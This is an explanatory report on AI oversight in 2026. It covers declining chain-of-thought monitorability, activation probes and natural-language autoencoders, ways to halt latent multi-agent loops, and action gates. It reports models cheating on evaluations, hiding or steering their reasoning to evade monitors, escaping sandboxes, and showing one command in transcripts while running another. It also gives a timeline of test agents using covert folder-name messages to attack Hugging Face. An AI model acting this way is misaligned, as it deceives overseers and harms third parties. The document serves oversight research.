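OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concluded that reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring monitorability*, found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale OpenAI then used did not materially reduce monitorability. OpenAI had also caught misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought while training a new model, according to Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026).

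The text was never a full record, though. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

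Those percentages probably understate how useful the text is. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without the model mentioning it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Monitoring is also easier than passing the hint test, because a monitor needs only enough information to notice something wrong, not a complete account of the model's reasons.

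Sometimes a model writes too little reasoning to inspect. AISI put five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, for instance by looking up answers online or getting round network restrictions. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), some wrote almost no reasoning about the step where they cheated. Others considered whether the step counted as cheating, then cheated anyway. A monitor that reads such reasoning has evidence before the model acts, but this helps only if the monitor can block the action in time. When asked afterwards, the models identified their own wrongdoing and called it wrong less than half the time.

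### The decline in 2026

By May 2026, AISI expected oversight of AI to weaken. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on interviews with 25 experts to assess how oversight was likely to change. In an informal note of his own, Taylor rated current oversight as decent, since people could usually catch an AI that deliberately did something bad, but he warned that oversight might become harder. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reported that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

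Models can now do much more without writing out their work. AISI gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 about the December findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems that would take about six minutes. These times are estimates of how long a person would need, and Astra itself may take seconds.

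*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar result with a wider set of tasks. It estimates that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning is between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra gained most on tasks that need many steps in sequence, such as puzzles and chains of look-ups, where Korbak and colleagues' argument offered the most protection.

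A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of competition mathematics without writing out its reasoning may not be able to plan 40 minutes' worth of sabotage the same way, because sabotage inside a company involves finding files, reacting to errors and remembering what happened an hour ago. Still, monitoring can no longer rely on moderately difficult tasks leaving a written trace.

Models have also become better at controlling their reasoning text. OpenAI gave Astra more than 13,000 tasks with instructions to alter this text. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases when the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. AISI found a similar improvement when it told recent models to leave particular content out of their reasoning, but they still struggled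 to do so over tens of thousands of words.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors in tests, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, so the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions.

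All these measures are proxies. They show how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, or how well it follows an instruction to change its reasoning. AISI has no figure for how often models leave things out of their reasoning in real use. OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it pushed the model to evade monitoring. But a model that could hide something is already a problem for a person who might have to order a halt, because a clean chain of thought from that model is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

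Falling monitorability also makes a drop in flagged misbehaviour harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, which OpenAI presents as evidence of better alignment. But if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's violations and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would draw half as many flags for the same number of violations. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra, so the improvement may well be real, but the flags alone can't establish it.

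According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. It is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so the model best able to speed up self-improvement is also harder to monitor.

### What is causing it

OpenAI's explanation is that its models have become more capable. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, has said that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* summarises the company's position as being that neither changes to the architecture nor direct training pressure on the chain of thought caused the fall. This fits the original argument for monitoring. If models write out their reasoning because a task is too hard to do internally,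 a stronger model needs to write less. The decline should therefore continue as models improve, and AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

In September, The Information cited an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development" as saying that Astra uses recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. Such a model runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. Running 20 layers five times gives 100 sequential steps but requires storing the weights of only 20 layers. The feared end point of this approach is reasoning that stays in a form people can't read, which researchers call "neuralese".

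Pachocki answered that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's 2023 model. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence, and that OpenAI referred further questions to his post. *Astra is hard to monitor* treats OpenAI's use of recurrent depth as settled, but Pachocki stated only the limit on depth in his reply.

The limit on Astra's looping matters more than the looping itself. If GPT-4 had 100 layers (an invented figure), Astra could take at most 200 steps before writing, so a calculation of 10,000 steps would still have to pass through the text about 50 times. Doubling the depth doesn't obviously explain a nearly sevenfold rise in the difficulty of problems that a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, which gives some support to OpenAI's explanation. But difficulty measured in human minutes need not rise in proportion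 to depth, and a few extra steps could make a large difference on some problems. The design would also allow a later model to loop ten or a hundred times, which is why some researchers wanted companies to rule out even a small step in this direction.

Training can also damage the signal. If a training program gives lower marks to reasoning that mentions cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI once accidentally included this kind of grading in its reinforcement learning, then investigated and concluded that the effect on monitorability was unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, judged in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised.

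The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as good answers, might improve safety even if it makes the reasoning less useful to a monitor. It also suggests that a company might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. That would be hard for a company racing competitors, because the gain would appear immediately in test scores, while the loss might go unnoticed until something went wrong.

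Training data may be another cause. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that recent data contain many descriptions of companies reading chains of thought, so a model can learn from them that its own reasoning is being read. According to 凤凰网, Gemini 4 Argon wrote during tests that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the runs of one test. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was present.

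In a November study, OpenAI counted how often six models wrote down a suspicion that they were in a test. Depending on the model, the rate was 57% to 83.7% of attempts in one test and 4.6% to 23.5% in real use of Codex, the company's coding agent. The models therefore wrote down this suspicion far more often when it was correct, although they also raised many false suspicions. A company that measures its monitor's miss rate in tests can't assume the rate will be the same during real research, where the model may behave differently. The figures count only written suspicion, so a fall in a later model might mean that it suspects tests less often or that it no longer writes its suspicions down.

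### When more text made the monitor worse

Giving a monitor more information can make it miss more violations. In one AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the monitor, reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It failed to flag 19% of them when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought.

According to Exame, OpenAI's system card for the model gives neither the number of records in the comparison nor a reason for the worse result. If the two rates are treated as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the 32-point gap would run from about 4 to 60 points with 20 records, and from about 23 to 41 with 200. A rise in the miss rate is also hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flags fewer records overall will miss more violations and raise fewer false alarms.

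The monitor may have accepted a plausible excuse for the violation in the reasoning, or missed the relevant action because the text was so long. The monitor and the agent may also have shared blind spots because they were models of the same family, a risk that AISI raises. The obvious way to test this last explanation would have been to use another company's model as the monitor, but OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI says that this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

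Some outside evidence supports the excuse explanation. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Human reviewers can be misled in the same way. According to Help Net Security, coding agents at AI companies submit their work with their own account of it, and reviewers tend to accept the stated intention.

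These results don't justify discarding the reasoning. In other tests, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, monitors caught problems when they could read the reasoning that they missed without it. A company can run one monitor that sees only actions and another that sees everything, and treat a flag from either as an alarm. In the AISI case, the pair would have missed at most 19%, because the action monitor alone caught the other 81%. They would have missed about 10% (0.19 × 0.51) if their mistakes were independent, but the mistakes of monitors from the same family probably aren't. The drawback of using two monitors is that their false alarms add up.

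A monitor that checks only actions can also miss a lot. In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for the newest model AISI tested, which it identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

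The 45% figure excludes refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there (0.36 × 0.45). AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. This is some reason to keep investing in sandboxes, because a stronger sandbox forces the agent to do more to escape, which gives a monitor more to detect.

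### Reading the activations

Activations exist whether or not a model writes anything, so a method that could read them would also work on latent computation. The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers collect activations from situations where they know the answer, for example whether the model was lying, and fit a formula that separates the two groups:

*s* = *u* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the activation vector, *u* is a list of fitted numbers of the same length, and *b* sets the threshold. If *s* is above zero, the probe raises an alarm. The calculation takes so little compute that a company can run it on every token. But a probe finds only what it was trained to find, and it may pick up something that merely accompanied the lies in the training examples, such as a nervous tone. Taylor's note from May gives a hopeful but limited result for tools that look inside a model. When researchers built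 a model with a hidden goal that the model was aware of, such tools could usually uncover it. A goal that arises by accident in training, and that the model can't describe, may be much harder to find.

A natural language autoencoder describes activations without needing a list of things to look for. It consists of two language models trained together. The verbaliser receives an activation vector *h* and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor receives only that description and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original vector. Training rewards the pair for making the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small, so the description has to carry information about the vector.

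Suppose an agent is repairing a program and its written reasoning discusses only the repair. The verbaliser might describe its activations as "looks for the bug; the task seems artificial, perhaps a test". Anthropic, which developed the method, found similar descriptions when it audited a Claude model before release. The model seemed to suspect it was being tested even when it had not written so. Counts of written suspicion, such as those in OpenAI's November study, would miss these cases. Likewise, thezvi describes GPT-6 Astra as highly aware of evaluations, "including silently".

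The description may still be wrong, because training rewards an accurate reconstruction of the vector, and a false sentence can help with that. The verbaliser is a language model that has learned what coding tasks usually look like, so it can add a likely detail that the vector doesn't contain. The two models may also come to use a word with something other than its ordinary meaning. If "test" helps the reconstructor produce the vector for short, tidy tasks, the verbaliser will write "test" for those tasks, whether or not the vector represents a suspicion of being tested.

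A description of a vector can leave out something important even when its average error is small. If the vector's squared length is 25 and the squared error is 1, the description has lost only 4% of the vector by that measure, but the important part could be in that 4%.

Researchers can check a description by changing it. For example, they might replace "perhaps a test" with "a real customer's program" and have the reconstructor turn the new text into a vector. They then put that vector into the running model and see whether its behaviour changes as expected. If nothing changes, the original phrase probably didn't describe anything that affected the behaviour. The check takes time and requires a copy of the model to experiment on, so it is better suited to an investigation during a pause than to a decision needed within a minute.

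The amount of computing required also limits live use. If the verbaliser is as large as the model it observes and writes 100 tokens for each description, describing every token takes about 100 times as much computing as producing it. Describing one token in 1,000 adds only about 10%, but a brief thought can easily fall between two samples. A company could run probes, which need little computing, on everything and run the verbaliser only when a probe raises an alarm, but it would then miss whatever the probes don't recognise.

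OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring but doesn't yet regard the problem as solved, according to Financial Express. Tomek Korbak, who co-wrote the 2025 paper and now works at OpenAI, said on X in September that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", reports The Stack, a technology news site.

Each new generation of models makes inspection harder, because researchers fit probes and verbalisers to one set of weights, and the same thought may produce different activations in the next model. Monitors that read text and actions have a milder version of this problem, since their rules are based on the old model's behaviour until someone updates them. If a company finishes a new model every month or two and puts it to work the same day, that model does its first research while being monitored with tools made for its predecessor.

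## Stopping between rounds of unreadable computation

A company that can't read a model's activations can still halt the work wherever its own software passes the result of one round to the next. At that point the vectors are in ordinary memory, and the software can forward, hold or delete them.

*Recursive Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RecursiveMAS, a system with several such handoffs for every question. It connects language models in a loop in which they exchange vectors instead of written messages. The models are small, with at most 9 billion parameters (weights) each. Zou and colleagues froze those weights and trained only the links, small networks that carry vectors within and between the models. The weights of both the models and the links stay fixed while the system answers a question.

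### One problem through the loop

In one test problem, the task is to count the whole numbers *n* greater than 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power. These are the divisors of 24 other than 1, so the answer is 7.

Three models work on the problem, each with written instructions. The Planner is to set out the steps, the Critic is to improve the plan, and the Solver is to give the answer.

1. The Planner processes the question and produces a vector in its last layer. Ordinarily it would turn this vector into a word. Instead, an inner link converts the vector into a form that the Planner accepts as input, and the Planner takes another step from there. After several dozen steps it has a sequence of vectors and no text.
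2. An outer link converts the sequence into a form that the Critic accepts. The Critic takes it in together with the question and produces vectors of its own.
3. Another outer link passes the Critic's vectors to the Solver, which does the same.
4. The Solver's vectors go back to the Planner, and the next round begins.
5. In the last round, the Solver writes its answer as text.

The links apply these formulas to each vector *h*:

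*R*ᵢₙ(*h*) = *h* + *W*₂ σ(*W*₁*h*)

*R*ₒᵤₜ(*h*) = *W*₃*h* + *W*₂ σ(*W*₁*h*)

*W*₁, *W*₂ and *W*₃ are matrices (tables of trained numbers), and each link has its own. The function σ keeps large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero, which lets the link learn more than simple scaling and mixing. The inner link adds its result to the original *h*, so it only has to learn a correction. The outer link first multiplies *h* by *W*₃, because the receiving model may use vectors of a different length.

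After one round the system answered 6, because the Solver wrongly excluded *n* = 24 along with *n* = 1. After two or three rounds it answered 7. Zou and colleagues also ran a version whose models exchange text. In that version, the Planner wrote that the answer was the number of divisors of 24 greater than 1, so an observer could have checked the plan before the Solver started. The latent version produced nothing readable until the end.

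An observer of the latent version can still stop it mechanically, using a rule that is fixed in advance and works whatever the vectors contain. An informed stop requires evidence about the computation in progress.

### Capping the number of rounds

The simplest mechanical stop is a counter in the program that runs the loop. After the permitted number of rounds, the program deletes the vectors or has the Solver write its answer. The rounds are too short for a person to step in between them. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, three rounds took 2,320 seconds with the larger of two groups of models. If that is the time for the whole set, each problem took under five seconds, or about a second and a half per round.

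A low cap on the number of rounds may reduce accuracy only slightly. In Zou and colleagues' results, the system scored 86.3% on MATH500 after one round and 88.2% after three. Stopping after one round would have saved about a quarter of the runtime.

Seddik and Fard (2026), in *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems*, rebuilt the system and didn't find that gain. Their copy scored 87.7% on MATH500 after one round and 86.6% after three. On AIME 2026, a set of 30 harder competition problems, its score fell from 86.7% to 60.0%. The size of that fall is uncertain, because scores on so few problems vary a lot between training runs. But even after they improved the training, their best one-round system averaged 75.4% over six tests and their best three-round system averaged 74.0%. The case for many rounds is therefore weak, at least for models of this size.

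The counter provides almost no evidence about what the system computed, because it records only how long the computation ran. A cap of three rounds will not catch a harmful plan that forms in the first round. *LatentLens* (2026) warns that latent exchanges can also spread errors between agents without leaving a trace in text.

A cap on rounds also doesn't limit the work done in each round. Three models over three rounds take nine turns, and the last turn produces text. If each of the other eight turns runs for 80 latent steps, the system takes 640 steps that nobody can read. Raising the limit to 800 steps a turn would allow 6,400 within the same three rounds, so the company should cap the steps too. It also needs to carry the count over between runs of the same task, because an agent could otherwise feed the answer from one run into a new run and reset the count to zero.

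An advantage of halting at this point is that there may be nothing to undo. In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, the system can search the web but does so only in the final round. Deleting the vectors before that round would have ended the task before the system interacted with anything outside itself.

### Leaving the loop early

RecursiveMAS always completes the number of rounds that its operator sets. An early exit would instead end the loop when more work no longer seems useful. For example, the program could measure how far the vectors *H* moved in round *r*,

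δᵣ = ‖*H*ᵣ − *H*ᵣ₋₁‖ / ‖*H*ᵣ₋₁‖

and stop when δᵣ falls below 1%. It could also have the Solver write a provisional answer after each round and stop when two in a row agree. On the problem above the answers were 6, 7 and 7, so this rule would have run all three rounds and saved nothing. A rule that stopped as soon as the answer sounded confident might have accepted the 6, since the Solver's written solution showed no doubt.

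An early exit shows only that the computation has settled, which can happen whether it has produced a sound proof or a plan to corrupt a test. Some computations never settle, so the rule also needs a cap on the number of rounds. The quantity that triggers the exit comes from the same computation the rule is meant to stop. If training rewarded answers that took many rounds, the models might learn to keep their vectors changing.

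For these reasons, an early exit mainly saves computing time, but it also provides one useful warning sign. If a kind of task normally settles in two rounds and one case is still changing after nine, someone can hold that case for review.

### Forcing the vectors into text

A company can require text between rounds in two ways. It can have a decoder describe the vectors but still pass the vectors to the next model. The description may be wrong or incomplete, like the verbaliser's, and the next model still uses the unread vectors. Or the company can discard the vectors and pass on only the text, so that everything the next round uses from earlier rounds is text a monitor has had a chance to read.

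Replacing the vectors with text stops unread information from crossing the boundary between rounds and gives the monitor evidence in time to refuse the next round. The reasoning inside each round remains unreadable. A model could write something vague, or plan in latent steps and write down only the harmless part, although it would then have to work out the rest again in the next round. Some information may also be lost. If the vectors represent two plans the model is still considering, the text may contain only one of them.

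Zou and colleagues' comparison gives a first idea of the price. These are the MATH500 results for the larger group of models:

| Rounds | What the models exchange | Accuracy | Runtime | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Text | 84.2% | 2,401 s | 1,471 |
| 1 | Vectors | 86.3% | 1,701 s | 816 |
| 2 | Text | 84.4% | 3,958 s | 2,794 |
| 2 | Vectors | 87.1% | 1,974 s | 953 |
| 3 | Text | 85.8% | 6,010 s | 4,100 |
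| 3 | Vectors | 88.2% | 2,320 s | 893 |

At three rounds, the text system took 2.6 times as long as the latent system, used 4.6 times as many tokens and scored 2.4 points lower. It wrote text at all nine turns, while the latent system did so at only one, so each of the eight extra messages added about 400 tokens and, over the whole test, about 460 seconds. A company that wanted text only between rounds would need two extra messages instead of eight. By this rough estimate, they would add about 920 seconds, or 40%, to the latent system's runtime.

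None of these figures measures exactly how much performance a system would lose by adding a readable step, because they compare two differently trained systems. The links in the latent system were trained to carry vectors through to a correct answer. Nobody trained that system to continue after a program had replaced its vectors with words, so it might lose more than 2.4 points. It might lose less if a short summary held everything needed for the next round.

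Another comparison suggests that the extra time needed to pass text between models instead of vectors varies widely. In *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026) ran three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters in sequence. The models took 2.30 seconds and scored 58.3% on MATH500 with text, and took 1.84 seconds and scored 59.5% with vectors. When two specialist models reported to a larger one, text took 2.5 times as long as vectors but scored higher on MATH500 (80.6% against 76.8%).

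People would take far longer to read the text than the system takes to run. A message of 400 tokens is about 300 words, which takes over a minute to read. Two messages for each of 500 problems would take about 20 hours to read, while the latent system finishes the test in 39 minutes. A second model would therefore do most of the reading, and it would have the weaknesses of AI monitors.

Developers also have a reason to keep text out of the loop during training. To train the links, a program works backwards from the final answer and calculates how a small change to each vector would have altered it. If a model is 99% sure of its next word, a small change to the vector leaves the word almost certainly the same, so hardly any of this signal gets through. Zou and colleagues show that, apart from a constant factor, the share that survives is at most

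1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

where the *p*'s are the probabilities of the possible words. With 0.99 for one word and 0.01 for another, that is about 0.02. Two such handoffs in a row would leave 0.0004, whereas a link passes on nearly the whole signal. The proof treats the links as they are at the start of training, and reinforcement learning can train models that write text without sending a signal back through the words. Still, a team that trains its system this way would find a rule requiring text between rounds costly, and would probably argue against it.

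### What the transferred vectors contain

The usual training scores only the final answer, so the vectors passed along the way can take any form that doesn't hurt the score. Seddik and Fard found that, in their copies of RecursiveMAS, these vectors held relatively more of what the sender had been given and less of what it was supposed to contribute. Translating the Planner's vectors into English therefore might not produce an orderly plan.

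Vectors for unrelated questions also bunched together. One cluster held six questions, on topics including a trigonometric series, light passing through a prism and a particle in quantum mechanics. On a two-dimensional map of 200 sampled questions, these six lay within 2.8% of the map's width. When Seddik and Fard added a penalty for similar vectors, the same six spread over 56.4% of the width.

A system can still answer correctly with such vectors because every model also receives the question, and the Solver may work out the answer by itself. Run alone, the Solver from the larger group averaged 72.9% on the six tests, slightly above the 72.2% of the one-round system with standard training. Zou and colleagues report a much bigger advantage for the full system over a single model, so the two papers' results differ on how much the exchange contributes. But Zou and colleagues' own tests partly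 support a small contribution. RecursiveMAS scored 83.3% on MATH500 with no latent steps, compared with 86.8% with 80 steps. Blocking the exchange completely may lower scores by only a few points.

For forced text, an accurate translation may therefore be uninformative. When Seddik and Fard matched the vectors to the nearest words in the receiver's vocabulary, the standard system kept producing the same few words. An engineer could not tell from that output whether the decoder had failed or the vectors contained no plan.

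Different training can help. One of their methods, which they call causality, compares what the receiver would do after reading the sender's text with what it does after receiving the vectors:

*L* = (1/*n*) Σₜ *D*(*p*ₜ(text) ‖ *p*ₜ(vectors))

Here *p*ₜ is the set of probabilities the receiver gives to the possible words at position *t* of an *n*-word answer. *D* measures how far apart the two sets are, and is zero only when they match. Training lowers *L*, so the vectors come to affect the receiver much as the text would. An overseer needs this if the text is to stand in for the vectors.

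With their training methods, the decoded words were more varied and matched the sender's intended output more often. Average accuracy over the six tests also rose by up to 7.5 points, while the final answers became about 15% longer. Developers may adopt more legible vectors because they work better. The guarantee is limited, however, because training measured *L* on prepared texts, and in use the sender writes no text to compare its vectors with.

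### Putting a classifier on the handoff

A classifier such as a probe can score the vectors at each handoff, and the program can withhold any set that scores above a threshold. This adds little delay, so it suits rounds that last a second or two. If the classifier works, it gives a reason to stop this particular computation and shows which model sent the suspicious vectors and in which round.

The classifier would be weaker if harmless and harmful requests produced nearly the same vectors, because they would then get nearly the same score and no threshold would separate them. If the vectors mostly repeat the prompt, the classifier may learn to recognise topics. It would then stop an engineer's routine question about access permissions and pass a sabotage plan that began with a question about file formats.

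A suspicious pattern may also have no effect on the answer. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) separate the information a message contains from the information the receiver uses. In LatentMAS, a related system, they replaced the message with one the sender had produced for a different problem and kept everything else the same. For one 4-billion-parameter model, latent messages raised the MATH500 score by 15 points. With messages from the wrong problem, 8.33 of those points remained, so more than half the gain didn't depend on what the message contained about the problem being solved.

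On a set of easier problems, the correct message lowered that model's score by only 1 point, but the swap showed that this small change came from two larger effects that nearly cancelled out. Receiving a message from another problem lowered the score by 6.17 points, and having the right content raised it by 5.17. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) describes similar tests that replace the vectors with those from another task or with noise.

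The same experiment can help an engineer decide how to respond to an alarm. Suppose a classifier flags the Planner's vectors during a change to scoring code. The program runs the remaining steps in isolation, once with the flagged vectors and once with neutral ones. If the code contains a hidden flaw only when the flagged vectors are used, the engineer has good evidence that those vectors caused it. She would repeat both runs several times, because a single pair could differ by chance. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) proposes a similar monitor, which learns to recognize normal exchanges and flags those that are both unusual and a cause of harm.

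A classifier also goes out of date when the links change. For the larger group of models, Zou and colleagues trained 13.12 million parameters, 0.31% of the total, and put the cost at $4.27. A team could therefore afford to retrain the links every day. Moving the classifier to the sender's side of the outer link would help only partly, because after the Planner's first turn, each model's vectors depend on what earlier links delivered.

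### Safe models in an unsafe loop

A company may still need to watch the handoffs even if every model in the loop has passed its safety tests. Huzaifa and colleagues trained the links between models on harmless data, left the models unchanged, and measured how far each system complied with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 100. For the three models in sequence, the score rose from 3.2 with text to 31.7 with vectors. For two models it rose from 4.4 to 31.1, and for the specialist arrangement from 12.5 to 20.8.

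In the two-model system, the chance that the receiver would begin its reply to a harmful request with a refusal fell from 0.84 to 0.29. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that the link training rewarded completed tasks but not refusals, so the links may have learned to push the receiver towards an answer. The result comes from small models with fairly fragile refusals, and larger models may refuse more reliably. But a company still has to test the connected system, and retest it whenever the links change.

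### Saving the state before deciding

The company can save the vectors when it stops a loop. If each vector has 2,500 two-byte numbers, 80 vectors take up about 400 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. If the company also saves the question, the models, the links and the random settings, it can restart the computation from the same point.

When a task reaches its cap, the program can save the vectors and pause automatically, before anyone has looked for evidence of a problem. Engineers or other models can then take as long as they need to translate the vectors, try swapping them and run classifiers, and let the task continue if they find nothing wrong. Because a pause only delays the task, it doesn't require the strong evidence needed to cancel it.

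That holds until the Solver writes its output. If the output is a command that changes a file or starts another program, deleting the vectors will no longer undo the command's effects.

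## Stopping at actions and final outputs

Hidden computation can affect the improvement loop only if the agent produces something that another program or a person can use, such as a command, a network request, a change to shared code, a new experiment or a reported result. The programs that carry out commands accept only fixed formats, so this step can be read even if the computation before it cannot. For example, an agent may spend an hour in latent computation on a better training recipe, but the recipe doesn't change until the agent edits a file. A company can put a gate at this step, meaning a check that an action or output has to pass before it takes effect.

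A legible action can still have a hidden purpose. During the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents passed messages to each other by writing them into the names of folders they created on a software package server. Anyone looking at a single request would have seen an agent creating a folder. The record of an action can also be false. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out inside OpenAI by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, found that some agents had learned to run one command while their transcript showed another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such substitutions, all of them small. A gate should therefore take its information from the machine that executes the command, and the agent should not be able to edit that machine's log.

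### Why a check on the final output comes too late

The final output is what an agent hands over when it finishes, such as an answer, a piece of code or a report. The agent may take hundreds of actions to produce it. Checking only the final output is often enough, because an agent that writes bad code in its own copy of a project does no damage until somebody accepts the code. But that check comes too late for actions that can't be undone, such as sending data outside the company or breaking into another company's systems.

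The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. According to METR, they worked out within hours how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They continued for days because they expected the scoring program to also check how they had obtained the flag. It did not, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the agents' scores did not improve. A reviewer who looked only at their submissions would have found a correct flag or a failed task, and neither would have shown that hundreds of agents had attacked another company.

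### The Hugging Face incident, day by day

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test and meant each to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 of them found the improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. The times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
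| --- | --- |
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first note for other agents on the package server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time an OpenAI team notices the notes and the forbidden access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the server and resumes its cybersecurity tests |
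| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alarm at OpenAI points to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the test runs |
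| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |

The shutdown began 205 hours, or about eight and a half days, after the first secrets were stolen. Detection took 199 of those hours and the response took less than six. The attack had ended about six days before the shutdown began, so OpenAI's halt did not protect Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack itself, two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Hugging Face had first tried to analyze its log of more than 17,000 attack events with frontier models, but their safety filters blocked the analysis.

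The response was short but still left time for harm. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alarm of 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's network read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. At Hugging Face, the agents had gone from running code in one place to controlling several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. The shutdown was also incomplete at first. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that everything using this family of models was off, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more saved checkpoint.

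The delay is much longer if counted from an earlier warning. It was 22 days from the June alarm and 54 days from the day in May when agents first reached the internet. In both cases somebody at OpenAI had readable evidence. The June responders traced the alarm to the test and to the message board, then let the test continue. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or grasp what it meant. A National Law Review commentary suggests that OpenAI detected nothing until one of the targets began to track the attack. OpenAI's timeline shows instead that the company received a warning and didn't treat it as a reason to stop.

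OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to a severe alert. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. If the alert is severe, the people who receive it are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is false. That would cut the response time to about an hour, plus the time needed to stop every job. OpenAI also says that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but its researchers had used hindsight from the investigation to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. The monitors also read the chain of thought, so the claim is weak evidence about monitoring agents that reason in vectors.

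Anthropic and Meta have the same problem as OpenAI. Both have reported since July that their own models hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### From permission to audit

The earliest gate is a permission check before an action. OpenAI already offers one to customers of its coding agent. A second model reviews any command that needs elevated permissions, then blocks it or refers it to the user. This reviewer wasn't running during the July test. When OpenAI later applied it to some of the recorded runs, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

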